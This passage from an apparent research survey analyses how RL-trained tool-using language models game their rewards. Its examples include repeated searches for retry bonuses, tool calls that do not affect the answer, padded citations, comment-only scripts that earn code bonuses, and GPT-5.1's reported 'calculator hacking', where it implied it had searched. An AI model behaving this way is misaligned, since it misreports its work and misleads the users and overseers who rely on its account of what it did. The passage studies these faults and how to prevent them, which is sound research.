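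The team behind Menlo Research's *ReZero* appears to have changed the retry reward during development. The project's code page lists three runs with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on questions about a report on an Apollo mission. The first run allowed 10 turns and reached 31.25% accuracy. For the second, the team limited the retry reward to cases with "answers found" and raised the limit to 20 turns. Accuracy peaked at 46.88%. The wording could mean that the answer had to be right, but the rule in the paper requires only a well-formed answer.

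The rule and the turn limit both changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone. Raising the limit also increased the maximum reward for repeating a query, from 0.8 to 1.8 in the example above. The actual incentive may have been weaker than in that example. The code page lists six reward weights, the largest of which is 4. If that weight applied to correctness, a retry bonus of 0.1 would not have outweighed the reward for a correct answer.

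The third run removed the retry reward and kept the second run's other settings. Dao and Le report a peak accuracy of 25% without the reward and 46.88% with it. This is a proper comparison, but a small one. All the reported scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test of 32 questions, so the difference would be seven questions. Each setting was run only once, and both runs were unstable, with accuracy later falling to 0%.

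The collapse does not seem to come from the model collecting bonuses. It also happened without the retry reward, and according to Menlo Research, the total reward in the run with the bonus crashed after step 350. A model that had learned to collect retry bonuses should have kept its reward high while its accuracy fell. But Dao and Le leave analyzing the queries to future work, so their results don't show whether the extra searches were useful rewordings or copies.

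### Pangu DeepDiver's bonus for successful searches

Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Pangu DeepDiver*, trained seven-billion-parameter models on questions written to require searching the open web. They also wanted more searching, but their bonus doesn't grow with the number of queries. The model makes 14 attempts at each question. If every attempt without a search fails and at least one with a search succeeds, each successful attempt that searched receives an extra reward:

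extra reward = 1 if the attempt searched and its answer is right, and 0 otherwise

Not counting the reward for correct formatting, a right answer therefore earns 2 whether it comes after one search or after seven rounds of searching, the maximum. A wrong answer earns nothing, no matter how many queries came before it. Repeating a query doesn't increase the reward unless it leads to the right answer.

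A model can't exploit this rule by repeating searches, but the rule may also do very little to encourage searching. The bonus applies only when no attempt without a search was right, so every right answer in the group involved a search. The bonus doubles the reward for those answers and leaves the wrong ones at zero. Standard GRPO, which Shi and colleagues use, then cancels the doubling. If three of the 14 attempts are right, each gets an advantage of 1.91 with or without the bonus. When an attempt without a search succeeds, the rule gives no bonus, so it never favours a researched answer over a remembered one in the same group.

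The bonus can still affect training by giving correctness more weight relative to formatting. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would also make the updates larger on questions that need a search. But under the published formulas, most of the incentive to search must come from the ordinary accuracy reward, because attempts that include a search are correct more often.

The models searched more after reinforcement learning. The version based on Qwen2.5 went from 1.85 to 2.51 rounds of searching per question (a round can contain up to five queries), and its accuracy on the project's own test rose from 27.9% to 37.6%. The version based on Huawei's Pangu model went from 1.84 to 2.89 rounds, and its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 38.1%. In their experiment on the reward, Shi and colleagues varied how strictly the grader judged answers, so the experiment doesn't show what the search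 bonus contributed.

The extra searching seems to have helped on some questions and been mostly wasted on others. Shi and colleagues compared the Qwen-based model with R1-Searcher on English questions and averaged the scores from three automatic graders.

| Test | R1-Searcher | DeepDiver |
|---|---|---|
| Open-web questions, translated into English | 13.7%, 1.9 queries | 26.1%, 14.7 queries |
| HotpotQA | 57.9%, 2.3 queries | 58.4%, 10.4 queries |

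On HotpotQA, DeepDiver made more than four times as many queries as the other model and was half a percentage point more accurate. The two models differ in much more than their search rewards, including their training language and search engines, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But since DeepDiver's rule gives no extra reward for a second query, its many queries on HotpotQA look more like a habit encouraged by training on harder questions than an attempt to collect the bonus.

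### Limiting what a repeat can earn

The simplest remedy is to remove the bonus. OpenPipe dropped its credit for extra turns and still trained an accurate agent, though it also changed other parts of the reward. In ReZero, removing the bonus lowered peak accuracy, which is a reason to look for a safer bonus when a model stops too early.

The table compares several rules, using the earlier example of 19 searches followed by a wrong answer. The basic bonus is 0.1, and a wrong answer after one search earns 0 under every rule. The middle column assumes the model rewords each query without finding anything new.

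| Rule | Same query 19 times | 19 reworded queries | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for every search after the first | 1.8 | 1.8 | Dao and Le tested this kind of bonus in single runs |
| Pay for one extra search only | 0.1 | 0.1 | An illustration, not tested in either project |
| Halve the payment each time | 0.2 | 0.2 | Dao and Le left diminishing payments to future work |
| Pay only for new queries | 0 | 1.8 | An illustration, not tested in either project |
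| Pay for every extra search, deduct 0.1 for each duplicate | 0 | 1.8 | Dao and Le described a duplicate penalty, but its use is unclear |
| Pay once, and only if the answer is right | 0 | 0 | Shi and colleagues used this without isolating its effect |

A cap and a discount both keep the total bonus well below the value of a right answer, but they have different effects under GRPO. Suppose the model fails all eight attempts at a question, making five searches in four attempts and ten in the other four. Under the halving rule, the first four attempts earn 0.1875 each and the others just under 0.2. GRPO turns this difference into advantages of about −1 and +1, so training still pushes the model strongly towards searching more. If the bonus stops after one extra search, all eight attempts earn 0.1 and every advantage is zero. A cap is therefore safer than a discount, at least once the model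 routinely reaches the cap.

The cap still rewards the first repeat. Giving the bonus only for new queries, or deducting at least the bonus amount for each duplicate, removes that incentive if the copies are exact. Dao and Le describe a duplicate penalty of this kind, but say it was not among the four rewards used in the run they tested. The code page lists six weights for what appears to be the same run, so it is unclear whether the penalty was active. No result from the project shows that the penalty reduced repetition.

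A check for exact duplicates is also easy to get around. A model could search for "Apollo 13 crew" and then "crew of Apollo 13", and both would count as new. A measure of similar meaning would catch this, but it might also penalise a useful change such as "Apollo 13 backup crew", which adds only one word but refers to different people. Penalising repeats would also discourage the model from resending a query that timed out, which is a sensible thing to do. The software could exempt calls that returned an error.

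Another option is to set a budget for tool calls and penalise the model for exceeding it, which AI Engineer describes as a way to reduce wasted calls. This limits repetition whatever form the queries take, but like other call penalties, too small a budget discourages necessary searches on hard questions.

A designer could also reward new documents instead of new queries. Nineteen rewordings that returned the same page would then earn no more than one query. The model could still collect the bonus by searching for unrelated subjects, since every irrelevant page would be new. The designer would therefore also need a way to judge whether a page helps answer the question.

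## Tool calls that play no part in the answer

A tool call is decorative if its result has no effect on the model's reasoning or answer. For example, a search can return a new and relevant page, and the model can still give the answer it would have given anyway. The transcript alone rarely reveals this, because a model that already knew the answer can write the same words as one that learned it from the page.

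The evidence that rewards teach models to make tool calls that play no part in the answer is mixed. Two controlled comparisons support parts of this explanation. The paper that names the problem shows a single example of the behaviour, and OpenAI found a related case in one of its released models through its own monitoring.

### Changing what the tool returned

To test a call, take the transcript up to the point where the result arrived, replace the result with something else, and let the model continue. If the reasoning and the answer stay the same whatever the tool returns, the call was decorative. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun proves little. The test has to compare how often the model gives its answer under each condition:

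effect of the call = P(answer | original result) − P(answer | altered result)

The model that searched for Britney Spears's birthplace answered "McComb, Mississippi". If it gave that answer in 19 of 20 continuations with the original page and in 18 of 20 with an unrelated page, the effect would be 0.05, which could easily be chance. If it gave that answer in only 4 of 20 with the unrelated page, the effect would be 0.75, and the answer would clearly depend on the original page.

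A model can also fail this test because it read the altered result but couldn't work out what followed from it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) measured how closely models' conclusions follow the intermediate results that should determine them. When a tool carried out the last step, the measured gap fell below 0.03 in most configurations, so much of what looked like models ignoring the results was difficulty with that step. A model that sees an altered birth date but still reports the original age may have ignored the page or got the subtraction wrong.

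### When a search confirms what the model believed

Checking an answer with a tool call can be reasonable even if the result doesn't change the answer. Suppose the model is already 95% sure that Spears was born in McComb, searches to check, and finds a page that confirms it. If the tester replaces that page with a blank one, the model still answers McComb, so the call seems to play no part in the answer.

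Suppose also that a page is ten times as likely to name a town if that town is the right one. A page naming McComb raises the odds in favor of McComb from 19 to 1 to 190 to 1, or 99.5%. A page naming Kentwood, Louisiana, where Spears grew up, lowers them to 1.9 to 1, or about 66%. McComb is the best answer in every case, so the page's effect can't be detected from the final answer alone. It would show in the model's confidence or in a decision to search again.

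A confirming search therefore counts as used if a contradicting page would have changed something. Testing this takes three conditions.

| Model | Original page | No evidence | Page naming Kentwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores results | McComb | McComb | McComb, with no mention of the conflict |
| Checks its memory | McComb | McComb | Searches again or reports the conflict |
| Believes any page | McComb | A guess or no answer | Kentwood |

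Another approach is to make the model commit to an answer before the call and compare it with its answer afterwards. *ToolGate* (2026) did this with agents that answer questions about images. In 309 cases the agent's earlier answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, and the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). In the other 266 the agent kept its right answer, but the comparison can't show whether it considered the output and rejected it or simply ignored it. The labels are also noisy, since two runs of the automatic annotator disagreed on 35% of the calls.

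The model in the last row of the table passes the test for decorative calls, but it relies too heavily on what its tools return. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but false results from a web search, a code executor and a second language model. The models adopted the false search results 68.0% of the time on average, often in place of answers they had got right without tools. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) argues for comparing such results with a matched run in which the agent receives no evidence, and finds that persistently misleading evidence can leave an agent worse off than no evidence.

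Many language models rely too heavily on tools, so ignoring tools is not a general trait of language models. Evidence that training taught models to ignore tools therefore has to come from the trained models themselves.

### Why a model might call a tool and ignore it

Suppose a model earns 0.2 for a valid format, which requires at least one search, and 0.8 for a right answer. It is right 80% of the time from memory and 85% of the time if it reads the search results. Answering without a search earns 0.64 on average, searching and ignoring the results earns 0.84, and searching and reading them earns 0.88. Making the call therefore adds 0.20 to the average reward, five times the 0.04 added by reading the results.

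*MedAgent-R1* (2026) replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text at test time and compared how well models trained under different rewards answered medical questions. The score of the model trained on an outcome reward alone fell 5.18 points, from 74.56% to 69.38%. A model also rewarded for faithfulness to the evidence lost 16.62 points, and one trained only to imitate example transcripts lost 8.39 points. This is the clearest sign in these studies that the choice of reward changes how much a model depends on its tools.

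*MedAgent-R1* concludes that the outcome-only model largely ignores what it retrieves. The result fits that explanation, but a model that read the irrelevant text, rejected it as useless and relied on good medical knowledge would also lose little accuracy. Testing the model with evidence that contradicts its memory would distinguish the two explanations. The larger loss isn't entirely good either, since searches sometimes return irrelevant text and users would then want the model to cope.

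*EchoSpec* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe and tested it on questions whose evidence was no longer in the searchable collection. The untrained model declined to answer 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, that rate fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the random seed. The reward explains the change, because declining earns nothing and a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average.

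This before-and-after comparison shows that training made a model more likely to answer without support. But *EchoSpec* also reports that search agents weigh evidence well once they have it, and that their main weakness was stopping too early. Agents reached the primary evidence in 53–72% of attempts when one page repeated a claim, but in only 20–31% when eight pages did. An agent that stops at the repeated claims reads its search results but accepts them too soon, which is a different fault from making tool calls that play no part in the answer.

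### Tool-call hacking and its two signs

Ma and colleagues, who developed Proof-of-Use, define tool-call hacking as earning high rewards for format and correctness while the reasoning doesn't causally depend on what the tools return. They apply the term only to tools that retrieve information. With code or mathematical tools, they argue, the output usually becomes the answer and mistakes are visible, whereas retrieved text affects the answer indirectly and is easier to bypass. (Models can also write code that contributes nothing, which the next section covers.)

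They describe two signs. One is that meaningful changes to the results leave the reasoning and the answer unchanged, which is the test described above. The other is that the model's calls collapse onto a few tools or a fixed pattern. To measure the collapse, they use the normalized entropy of the model's tool use:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

Here K is the number of tools and pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i. H is 1 if the model uses every tool equally and 0 if it uses only one.

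DeepResearcher, which learned from format and answer rewards, had declining entropy over training. The Proof-of-Use model's entropy swung widely at first and then settled at an intermediate level. Ma and colleagues also retrained DeepResearcher with an additional tool, and that version sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. If the remaining 2.2% went to a single third tool, H for this version is about 0.22.

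They explain the collapse as a side effect of early success. Once one tool reliably leads to rewarded answers, training reinforces calls to it, and the model stops trying the others. This is plausible, but low entropy is weak evidence that the calls play no part in the answer. A model that reads every search result carefully and never needs another tool has an entropy of 0, while one that picks tools at random and ignores everything they return has an entropy of 1. Many of the test questions may need only the short extracts in search results.

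Ma and colleagues replaced the contents of a tool's response with the single word "content" and kept its structure. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. The Proof-of-Use model marked the response as unhelpful and wrote that it would try another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent across questions, but they print only one step and give no rate. They also don't show how DeepResearcher behaved before reinforcement learning, so the example can't establish that the reward taught this behavior.

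Some other results from Ma and colleagues suggest that DeepResearcher did use what it retrieved. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, a model answering without tools scored 13.5 and DeepResearcher scored 38.9. When they added a tool irrelevant to the task, DeepResearcher's score fell to 31.8. If its tool calls had mostly played no part in its answers, useless results should have done little harm. The drop makes more sense if the extra tool misled the model or replaced searches it needed.

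### How Proof-of-Use rewards the use of evidence

Proof-of-Use first gives an identifier to every item a tool returns. An item can be a web page, with its title, address and a short extract, or a paragraph from an opened page, a local collection or a knowledge graph. The model uses these identifiers in the declaration it makes after each tool response, before it continues reasoning.

The citation reward of +1 or −1 per step depends only on whether the declaration is valid, and an attempt without a tool call gets 0. The check does not cover what the items contain, so a model could pass it by declaring every response unhelpful and citing nothing.

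The evidence-perturbation reward does depend on the contents. The training software picks one validly declared step in the rollout and compares the model's probability of answering "yes, this helped" before and after a change to the results. If q is the original probability and q′ the new one, the reward is:

q − q′ if the model said yes, after off-topic text replaces the items it cited

q′ − q if the model said no, after a plausible passage written by another language model replaces one item

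A model gets a reward of 0.7 if it assigns a 90% probability that a page helps but only 20% when the page is off-topic, and a reward of 0 if it outputs yes in both cases.

This builds a version of the counterfactual test into training, but it measures the effect on the yes-or-no verdict, so the model could learn to judge a page's relevance accurately and still take its answer from memory. When the model's verdict was no, the reward also favours judging a made-up passage helpful even if it is false, which could encourage the overreliance that Yang and colleagues measured.

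The last part of the reward scores the answer by mixing two judgements. One is support, where GPT-4o-mini rates from 0 to 1 how well the cited items back the answer. The other is correctness against the answer key. The weight on support, α, falls as the model improves:

R_a = α·R_support + (1 − α)·R_correct

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c)))

Here c is a running average of the model's correctness, τ is the value of c at which support and correctness count equally, and κ controls how sharply the balance shifts. If we take τ = 0.5 and κ = 10 for illustration, α is 0.95 when the model gets 20% of answers right and 0.12 when it gets 70% right. Ma and colleagues introduced the shift because correctness alone gives too little feedback early in training, when most answers are wrong.

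The total reward is the average of the citation, perturbation and answer rewards, or −1 if the transcript is malformed. The table shows the total for four attempts, assuming that declarations are valid whenever the model searches, and that attempts citing a page that backs the answer get full support and a perturbation reward of 0.7. Attempts that don't cite such a page get 0 for both.

| Attempt | Model 20% right so far | Model 70% right so far |
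|---|---|---|
| Right answer, backed by the cited page | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer, backed by the cited page | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Right answer from memory, every search declared unhelpful | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Right answer from memory, no search | 0.02 | 0.29 |

Early in training, a wrong answer taken from a misleading page earns almost as much reward as a right one. Later, correctness affects the reward more, but so does searching without using the results. An answer from memory earns 0.63 if the model searches and dismisses the results, and only 0.29 if it doesn't search. An answer backed by evidence still earns the most, so this loophole matters mainly in groups where no answer is backed by evidence.

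### What the experiments show

Ma and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate transcripts that GPT-5 wrote in the required format. They kept only transcripts with three to ten steps and valid declarations at every step. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct on five of the seven test sets.

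| Test set | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher with an extra tool | Proof-of-Use, imitation only | Proof-of-Use, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 61.7 | 45.5 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.6 | 67.4 | 41.9 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 67.2 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 26.5 | 12.4 | 34.1 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

Proof-of-Use came first on all seven sets by this measure, but other models beat it on three, including HotpotQA, when answers were scored by word overlap with the answer key. GPT-4o-mini appears to have judged answers in both training and testing, so Proof-of-Use may have learned some of that judge's preferences. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contributed only 512 questions each, so the three-point gap on HotpotQA is uncertain, though the gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA is too large to dismiss.

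Reinforcement learning improved greatly on imitation alone, but the evidence rewards may not be the reason, because any reward for right answers might have improved the imitation-trained model. There is no comparison with the same imitation-trained model given ordinary format and answer rewards.

Ma and colleagues ran ablations that change one part of the reward at a time. When they removed the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed. A fixed mix of support and correctness learned more slowly and levelled off lower than the changing mix. Perturbing two steps per rollout instead of one gave steadier training and a better final result. They present these findings as training curves without final scores, and none of the ablations measures whether answers depend on the evidence.

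The Proof-of-Use model coped better with irrelevant tools than DeepResearcher. Adding one lowered its BioASQ score by 1.7 points, from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's score fell by 7.1. On PQArefEval, a second biomedical set, Proof-of-Use lost 0.4 points and DeepResearcher lost 4.5. A likely reason is that the Proof-of-Use model learned to mark responses as unhelpful. These smaller losses are better evidence of a practical benefit than the balance of tool calls, but they don't show how often either model's answer would stay the same if the page it cites were changed.

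### Could a model game the citations too?

The easiest way for a model to game citations is to cite every page it retrieves. Suppose a search returns five pages and two of them give Spears's birthplace. If the model cites one of those two, the perturbation replaces only that page, and the other still makes the response helpful. The probability of "yes" might fall from 0.95 to 0.85, which earns the model 0.10. If the model cites all five, the software replaces them all, the probability might fall to 0.05, and the model earns 0.90. The citation check accepts any page the tool returned, and the extra citations give the support judge more text in which to find backing. One term in Proof-of-Use can therefore reward excess citations, and no term discourages them.

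*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this citation hacking. The paper's reward uses a language model to judge whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer, and subtracts a penalty of up to 1 for irrelevant citations. The penalty is a precaution, so it doesn't show that a model had learned the trick.

*DR Tulu* (2025) checks citations claim by claim. A judge gives each claim 1 if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The judge also rates whether the text is relevant, and a separate score measures the share of cited identifiers that exist. This is much stricter than only checking that the identifiers exist. But the judge rates all the text cited for a claim together, so a claim that cites irrelevant sources alongside a good one might still pass.

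A harder problem arises when a model answers from memory and then cites a page that happens to agree. Every claim has support and every citation is relevant, but the answer didn't depend on the page. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives its citation reward only when the final answer is correct, but this doesn't catch correct answers recalled from memory.

Citation rewards check whether the answer agrees with the evidence, but an answer is grounded only if it depends on the evidence. Whether the model relies on memory or on its sources changes the answer only when the two disagree. A model that remembers Francis as pope will find no current page to support that answer, so its support score falls and training favours the page over memory. Training on questions whose answers contradict the model's memory would therefore teach it more than training on questions it already answers correctly. When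 memory and the page agree, answering from memory does little harm, and the user still gets a reference to check.

### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

OpenAI found that GPT-5.1, which it released in November 2025, made tool calls that played no part in its answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the model using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They call this calculator hacking.

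A user might ask for the current price of a product, and the model might send a sum to the browser tool, then reply as if it had looked the price up. A log would show that the model used the browser, but the price in the reply would be the same whatever the result of the sum. The same calculation could be useful if the user had asked for arithmetic, so the misbehaviour is presenting it as a search.

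OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this as reward hacking and says that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour it measured. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". This label suggests that the model uses the calculator because a sum returns no pages to cite, a motive the other descriptions leave out.

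Neither Williams and colleagues nor OpenAI's accompanying article identifies the reward that taught the behaviour or describes a fix. A reward for using the browser that never checked what the call did would be enough to teach it, because a sum is an easy call to make and rarely fails. This explanation is an inference from the behaviour, and confirming it would require comparing training runs with and without the suspected reward.

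The published rates for later models are 11.0 per 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5.2 (about one in 9,000) and 35.2 for GPT-5.4 (about one in 2,800). OpenAI's simulation of the GPT-5.4 release had predicted 1.7 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 label the conversations, which came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The rates cover all turns, including those where the model had no reason to browse, so the share among turns with a browser call must be higher.

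GPT-5.4 stated facts that its own reasoning marked as untrue in 322.3 of every 100,000 turns. If OpenAI's ranking covers the same measurements, GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking was higher than that, and at least 29 times GPT-5.2's. Calculator hacking therefore became much rarer after GPT-5.1, although its rate roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

A separate test suggests that GPT-5.2 improved less in how honestly it responds when browsing fails. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test with questions that require browsing and a browser that returns an error on every call. GPT-5.1 Thinking responded deceptively 9.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 9.1%. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, deception of all kinds fell from 7.7% to 1.6% between the same two models.

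## Writing code that runs but computes nothing

A designer who wants a model to solve problems with Python can reward it for writing code that runs. This is easy to measure because the interpreter reports whether a script finished without an error. But a script can also finish without an error because it does almost nothing. If training makes such scripts more common because they earn the reward, the model has learned a shortcut.

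Two projects that trained models to answer questions about images added a bonus for using code, and both report that their models wrote scripts containing only comments. Neither project counted these scripts, so their reports don't show how often this happens. In mathematics, one team penalised failing code and saw no improvement, while several teams left execution out of the reward and still trained models that rely heavily on code.

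### Four scripts for one problem

In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues give the example of counting the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. There are 466 divisible by at least one and 66 divisible by both, so the answer is 400.

Suppose the model has already worked this out in its text and then writes a script. The table's last column shows what each script would print if the model had wrongly counted 65 numbers divisible by both and reached 401.

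| Script | Output | Output after the miscount |
|---|---|---|
| `# No code is needed here.` | nothing | nothing |
| `print(400)` | 400 | 401, because the model copies its own answer |
| `print(466 - 66)` | 400 | 401, because the model writes 65 instead of 66 |
| `print(sum((n % 3 == 0) != (n % 5 == 0) for n in range(1, 1000)))` | 400 | 400 |

All four scripts run, so they would earn the same reward for execution. Python skips the comment. The second script looks like a confirmation but only repeats the text. The third only does a subtraction that the model could easily do itself and leaves out the counting, where a mistake is more likely. A model might prefer the third script because such a short script is very unlikely to fail.

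The last script counts the numbers from scratch, so it is a real check even when its result agrees with the text. In an example from *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025), the model solved a problem in words, ran code to verify the result, found an inconsistency and corrected its answer.

A simple script doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut. In a transcript from their 2025 preprint, Bai and colleagues show a model deriving the expression 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ and stating that its maximum is √(324² + 432²). The model's script defines θ and the expression but uses neither. It only evaluates the square root, which is 540, so it would not have caught a mistake in the derivation. But the reward depended only on the answer, so the model gained nothing merely from running code, and the square root did need calculating.

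### Comment-only code in CodeDance

In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, to write Python that crops, measures or draws on an image. The model first learned to imitate 34,000 example transcripts, then trained with GRPO. In one version, they added a bonus for successful tool calls in attempts with a right answer, which they call a DeepEyes-style reward after an earlier project.

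They print part of the log from one attempt under this reward. The model had used up its turns, and the software had prompted it to answer without running more code. It gave the correct answer, 5, and then added a code block containing only a comment that no code was needed because the answer was visible in the image. The log records an accuracy of 1.0, a tool success rate of 1.0 and a total score of 1.8.

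The attempt also had a format score of −1.0. If the right answer contributed no more than 1 to the total, the tool bonus must have contributed at least 0.8. Song and colleagues present the comment as the code that earned this credit. This is not certain, because the model had also submitted an earlier code block, whose contents do not appear in the printed part of the log.

Making the bonus depend on a right answer did not prevent the shortcut. If the model can answer without code, adding a comment raises the reward without risking the answer. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are right and four include a comment that counts as a successful call. GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the other four −1, whatever the size of the bonus. So on the easiest questions, the whole update pushes the model towards adding code, and a comment is about the easiest code to write.

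### The same bonus for zooming and for Python

The bonus came from Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, who designed it for a model whose only tool was zooming in on an image. The model writes the coordinates of a rectangle, and the software returns that part of the picture. In early attempts, the model was reluctant to zoom and often chose unhelpful regions. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a conditional term to the reward:

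R = R_answer + R_format + R_tool, with R_tool included only if the answer is right and the model zoomed at least once

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this bonus gives the model no guidance on which tools to use or how. Zooming in on empty sky earns the same bonus as zooming in on the relevant object. A second zoom earns nothing extra, so the bonus doesn't encourage repeated calls.

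Zheng and colleagues' model scored 90.1% on V*, a test of small details in large images, compared with 71.2% for the untrained model. They say its zooming became frequent during training and then more selective, and they do not report that it learned to zoom pointlessly.

The choice of training questions may have helped. Zheng and colleagues removed questions that an untrained model always or never got right. For questions about fine detail, they kept only those that the model could solve by looking at the correct region. A well-aimed zoom therefore made the model more likely to answer correctly, which the bonus required. A crop also always returns part of the image, while a Python script can return nothing. These are only plausible explanations, since nobody replaced the crops with irrelevant ones to see whether the answers changed.

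*DeepEyesV2* (2025) applied the same bonus to Python code. In a preliminary experiment, Qwen2.5-VL began reinforcement learning without first imitating examples. Without the bonus, it wrote some buggy scripts early on, then stopped using code and answered directly. With the bonus, it first wrote correct scripts that ran, but later settled on exactly one code block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.

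This comparison is the best evidence that the bonus caused the behaviour, because the bonus is the only difference described between the two conditions. But the experiment is preliminary, with no count of the comment-only scripts and no repeated runs.

*DeepEyesV2* concludes that a model needs to imitate examples of tool use before reinforcement learning. This may fix buggy code, but *CodeDance* gives reason to doubt that it prevents empty code. Its model had already trained on 34,000 examples but still wrote comment-only code under the DeepEyes-style bonus, which an empty script earns even if the model has learned to write useful ones.

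### A bonus that depends on difficulty

Song and colleagues replaced the bonus with one that shrinks as a question gets easier for the model. It has three factors:

bonus = w × d × (successful calls / all calls)

d = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(0.5 − μ))) − 0.2

Here w is 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for a wrong one, and μ is the share of attempts at the question that get it right. The table gives the bonus for an attempt in which every call succeeds, with eight attempts per question, as in training.

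| Right answers out of eight | Bonus with a right answer | Bonus with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 7 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 8 | −0.08 | – |

When all eight attempts are right, using code lowers an attempt's reward by 0.08. GRPO's scaling magnifies this small deduction. If four of the eight attempts used code, they now get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, the reverse of the result under the old bonus. If the model can reliably answer questions like the one in the log by looking at the image, this discourages it from writing code comments for them.

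Song and colleagues tested this deduction by changing the 0.2 in the formula to 0. With eight right answers, this changes the bonus from −0.08 to +0.12. As expected with a positive bonus, the model made substantially more tool calls. It was about as accurate as before.

On harder questions, the new bonus has the same weakness as the old one, because it doesn't depend on what a script does. If a script containing only a comment counts as a successful call, it earns as much as a useful calculation. Wrong answers also earn half the bonus, whereas the DeepEyes rule gave them none. GRPO magnifies even a small bonus when every attempt at a question fails, so the model could learn to write empty code when it can't solve a question.

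A second part of the reward penalizes failed code. Each turn whose code fails gets −0.5, and the turn before it gets −0.1, even if that turn's script worked. Training scales each penalty and applies it only to the text of the turn that received it. A script containing only comments never fails, so it can get the −0.1 penalty if the next turn fails, but never the −0.5 penalty for its own execution.

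Song and colleagues compared the rewards on seven benchmarks. The table gives averages, and the number of turns for the full method was calculated from its seven benchmark results.

| Training | Accuracy | Turns | Share of code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.6% | 1.71 | 0.96 |
| Answer and format rewards | 66.8% | 1.42 | 0.97 |
| The same, with the DeepEyes-style bonus | 65.6% | 2.26 | 0.97 |
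| The same, with the difficulty-based bonus | 67.5% | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| The same, with the difficulty-based bonus and the failure penalty | 68.1% | 1.35 | 0.99 |

Adding the DeepEyes-style bonus to the answer and format rewards increased the number of turns by more than half and lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points. Accuracy on CountBench, a counting test, fell from 89.0% to 83.1%, while accuracy on V* rose from 84.8% to 86.4%. With or without the bonus, 97% of the code ran, so tracking that share would not have revealed a problem.

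Training with the full method improved accuracy by only 1.3 points over the answer and format rewards alone. The resulting model averaged 1.00 turns on V* and on both counting benchmarks. Song and colleagues' formal definition counts the final answer as a turn, which would mean that the model wrote almost no code on these tests. But their example of a single-turn transcript includes a crop, which would mean about one script per question. Either way, the model hardly varied its use of code within each test, although the reward was meant to make it adapt to difficulty.

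The comparison also doesn't report how many comment-only scripts appeared under either bonus. It shows that the new reward led to fewer turns and higher average accuracy than the old one, but not that the new reward eliminated empty code.

### ToRL's penalty for code that fails

A designer can also penalise code that fails instead of rewarding code that runs. Li and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong answer −1, and any response containing code that failed to run lost a further 0.5.

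The penalty did not improve accuracy, according to the paper's training curves, though it gives no final figures. Li and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have encouraged the model to write overly simple code to avoid errors, making it harder to solve the problems, but they did not measure how simple the code was.

The incentive they describe does exist in the reward. A right answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one, while a failed script costs 0.5. If an ambitious script fails in a share f of attempts and a trivial one never fails, the ambitious script earns more on average only if

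increase in the chance of a right answer > f / 4

An ambitious script that fails 40% of the time therefore increases the model's expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. One that raises the chance by 8 points would help the user but lower the model's expected reward.

GRPO, which Li and colleagues used, makes this worse on problems that the model always gets wrong, because its scaling makes a small penalty count as much as a large one, as it does with a call penalty. All the model then learns from the hardest problems, where ambitious code might be most useful, is to avoid errors.

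Another, less worrying explanation for the lack of improvement is that the penalty was mostly redundant. Even without it, the share of code that ran rose during training, and code in correct responses failed less often than code in incorrect ones. By default the model could run only one script per response, so a failed script already left it with no other chance to compute anything. Comparing the scripts written with and without the penalty would help show which explanation is right.

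The failure penalty in CodeDance had better results. The share of code that ran rose from 0.91 to 0.99, and accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.1%. Li and colleagues lowered the reward for the whole response, while CodeDance penalized only the turns around the failure, which may have left useful reasoning elsewhere unpunished. But the tasks and models also differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Rewarding only the answer

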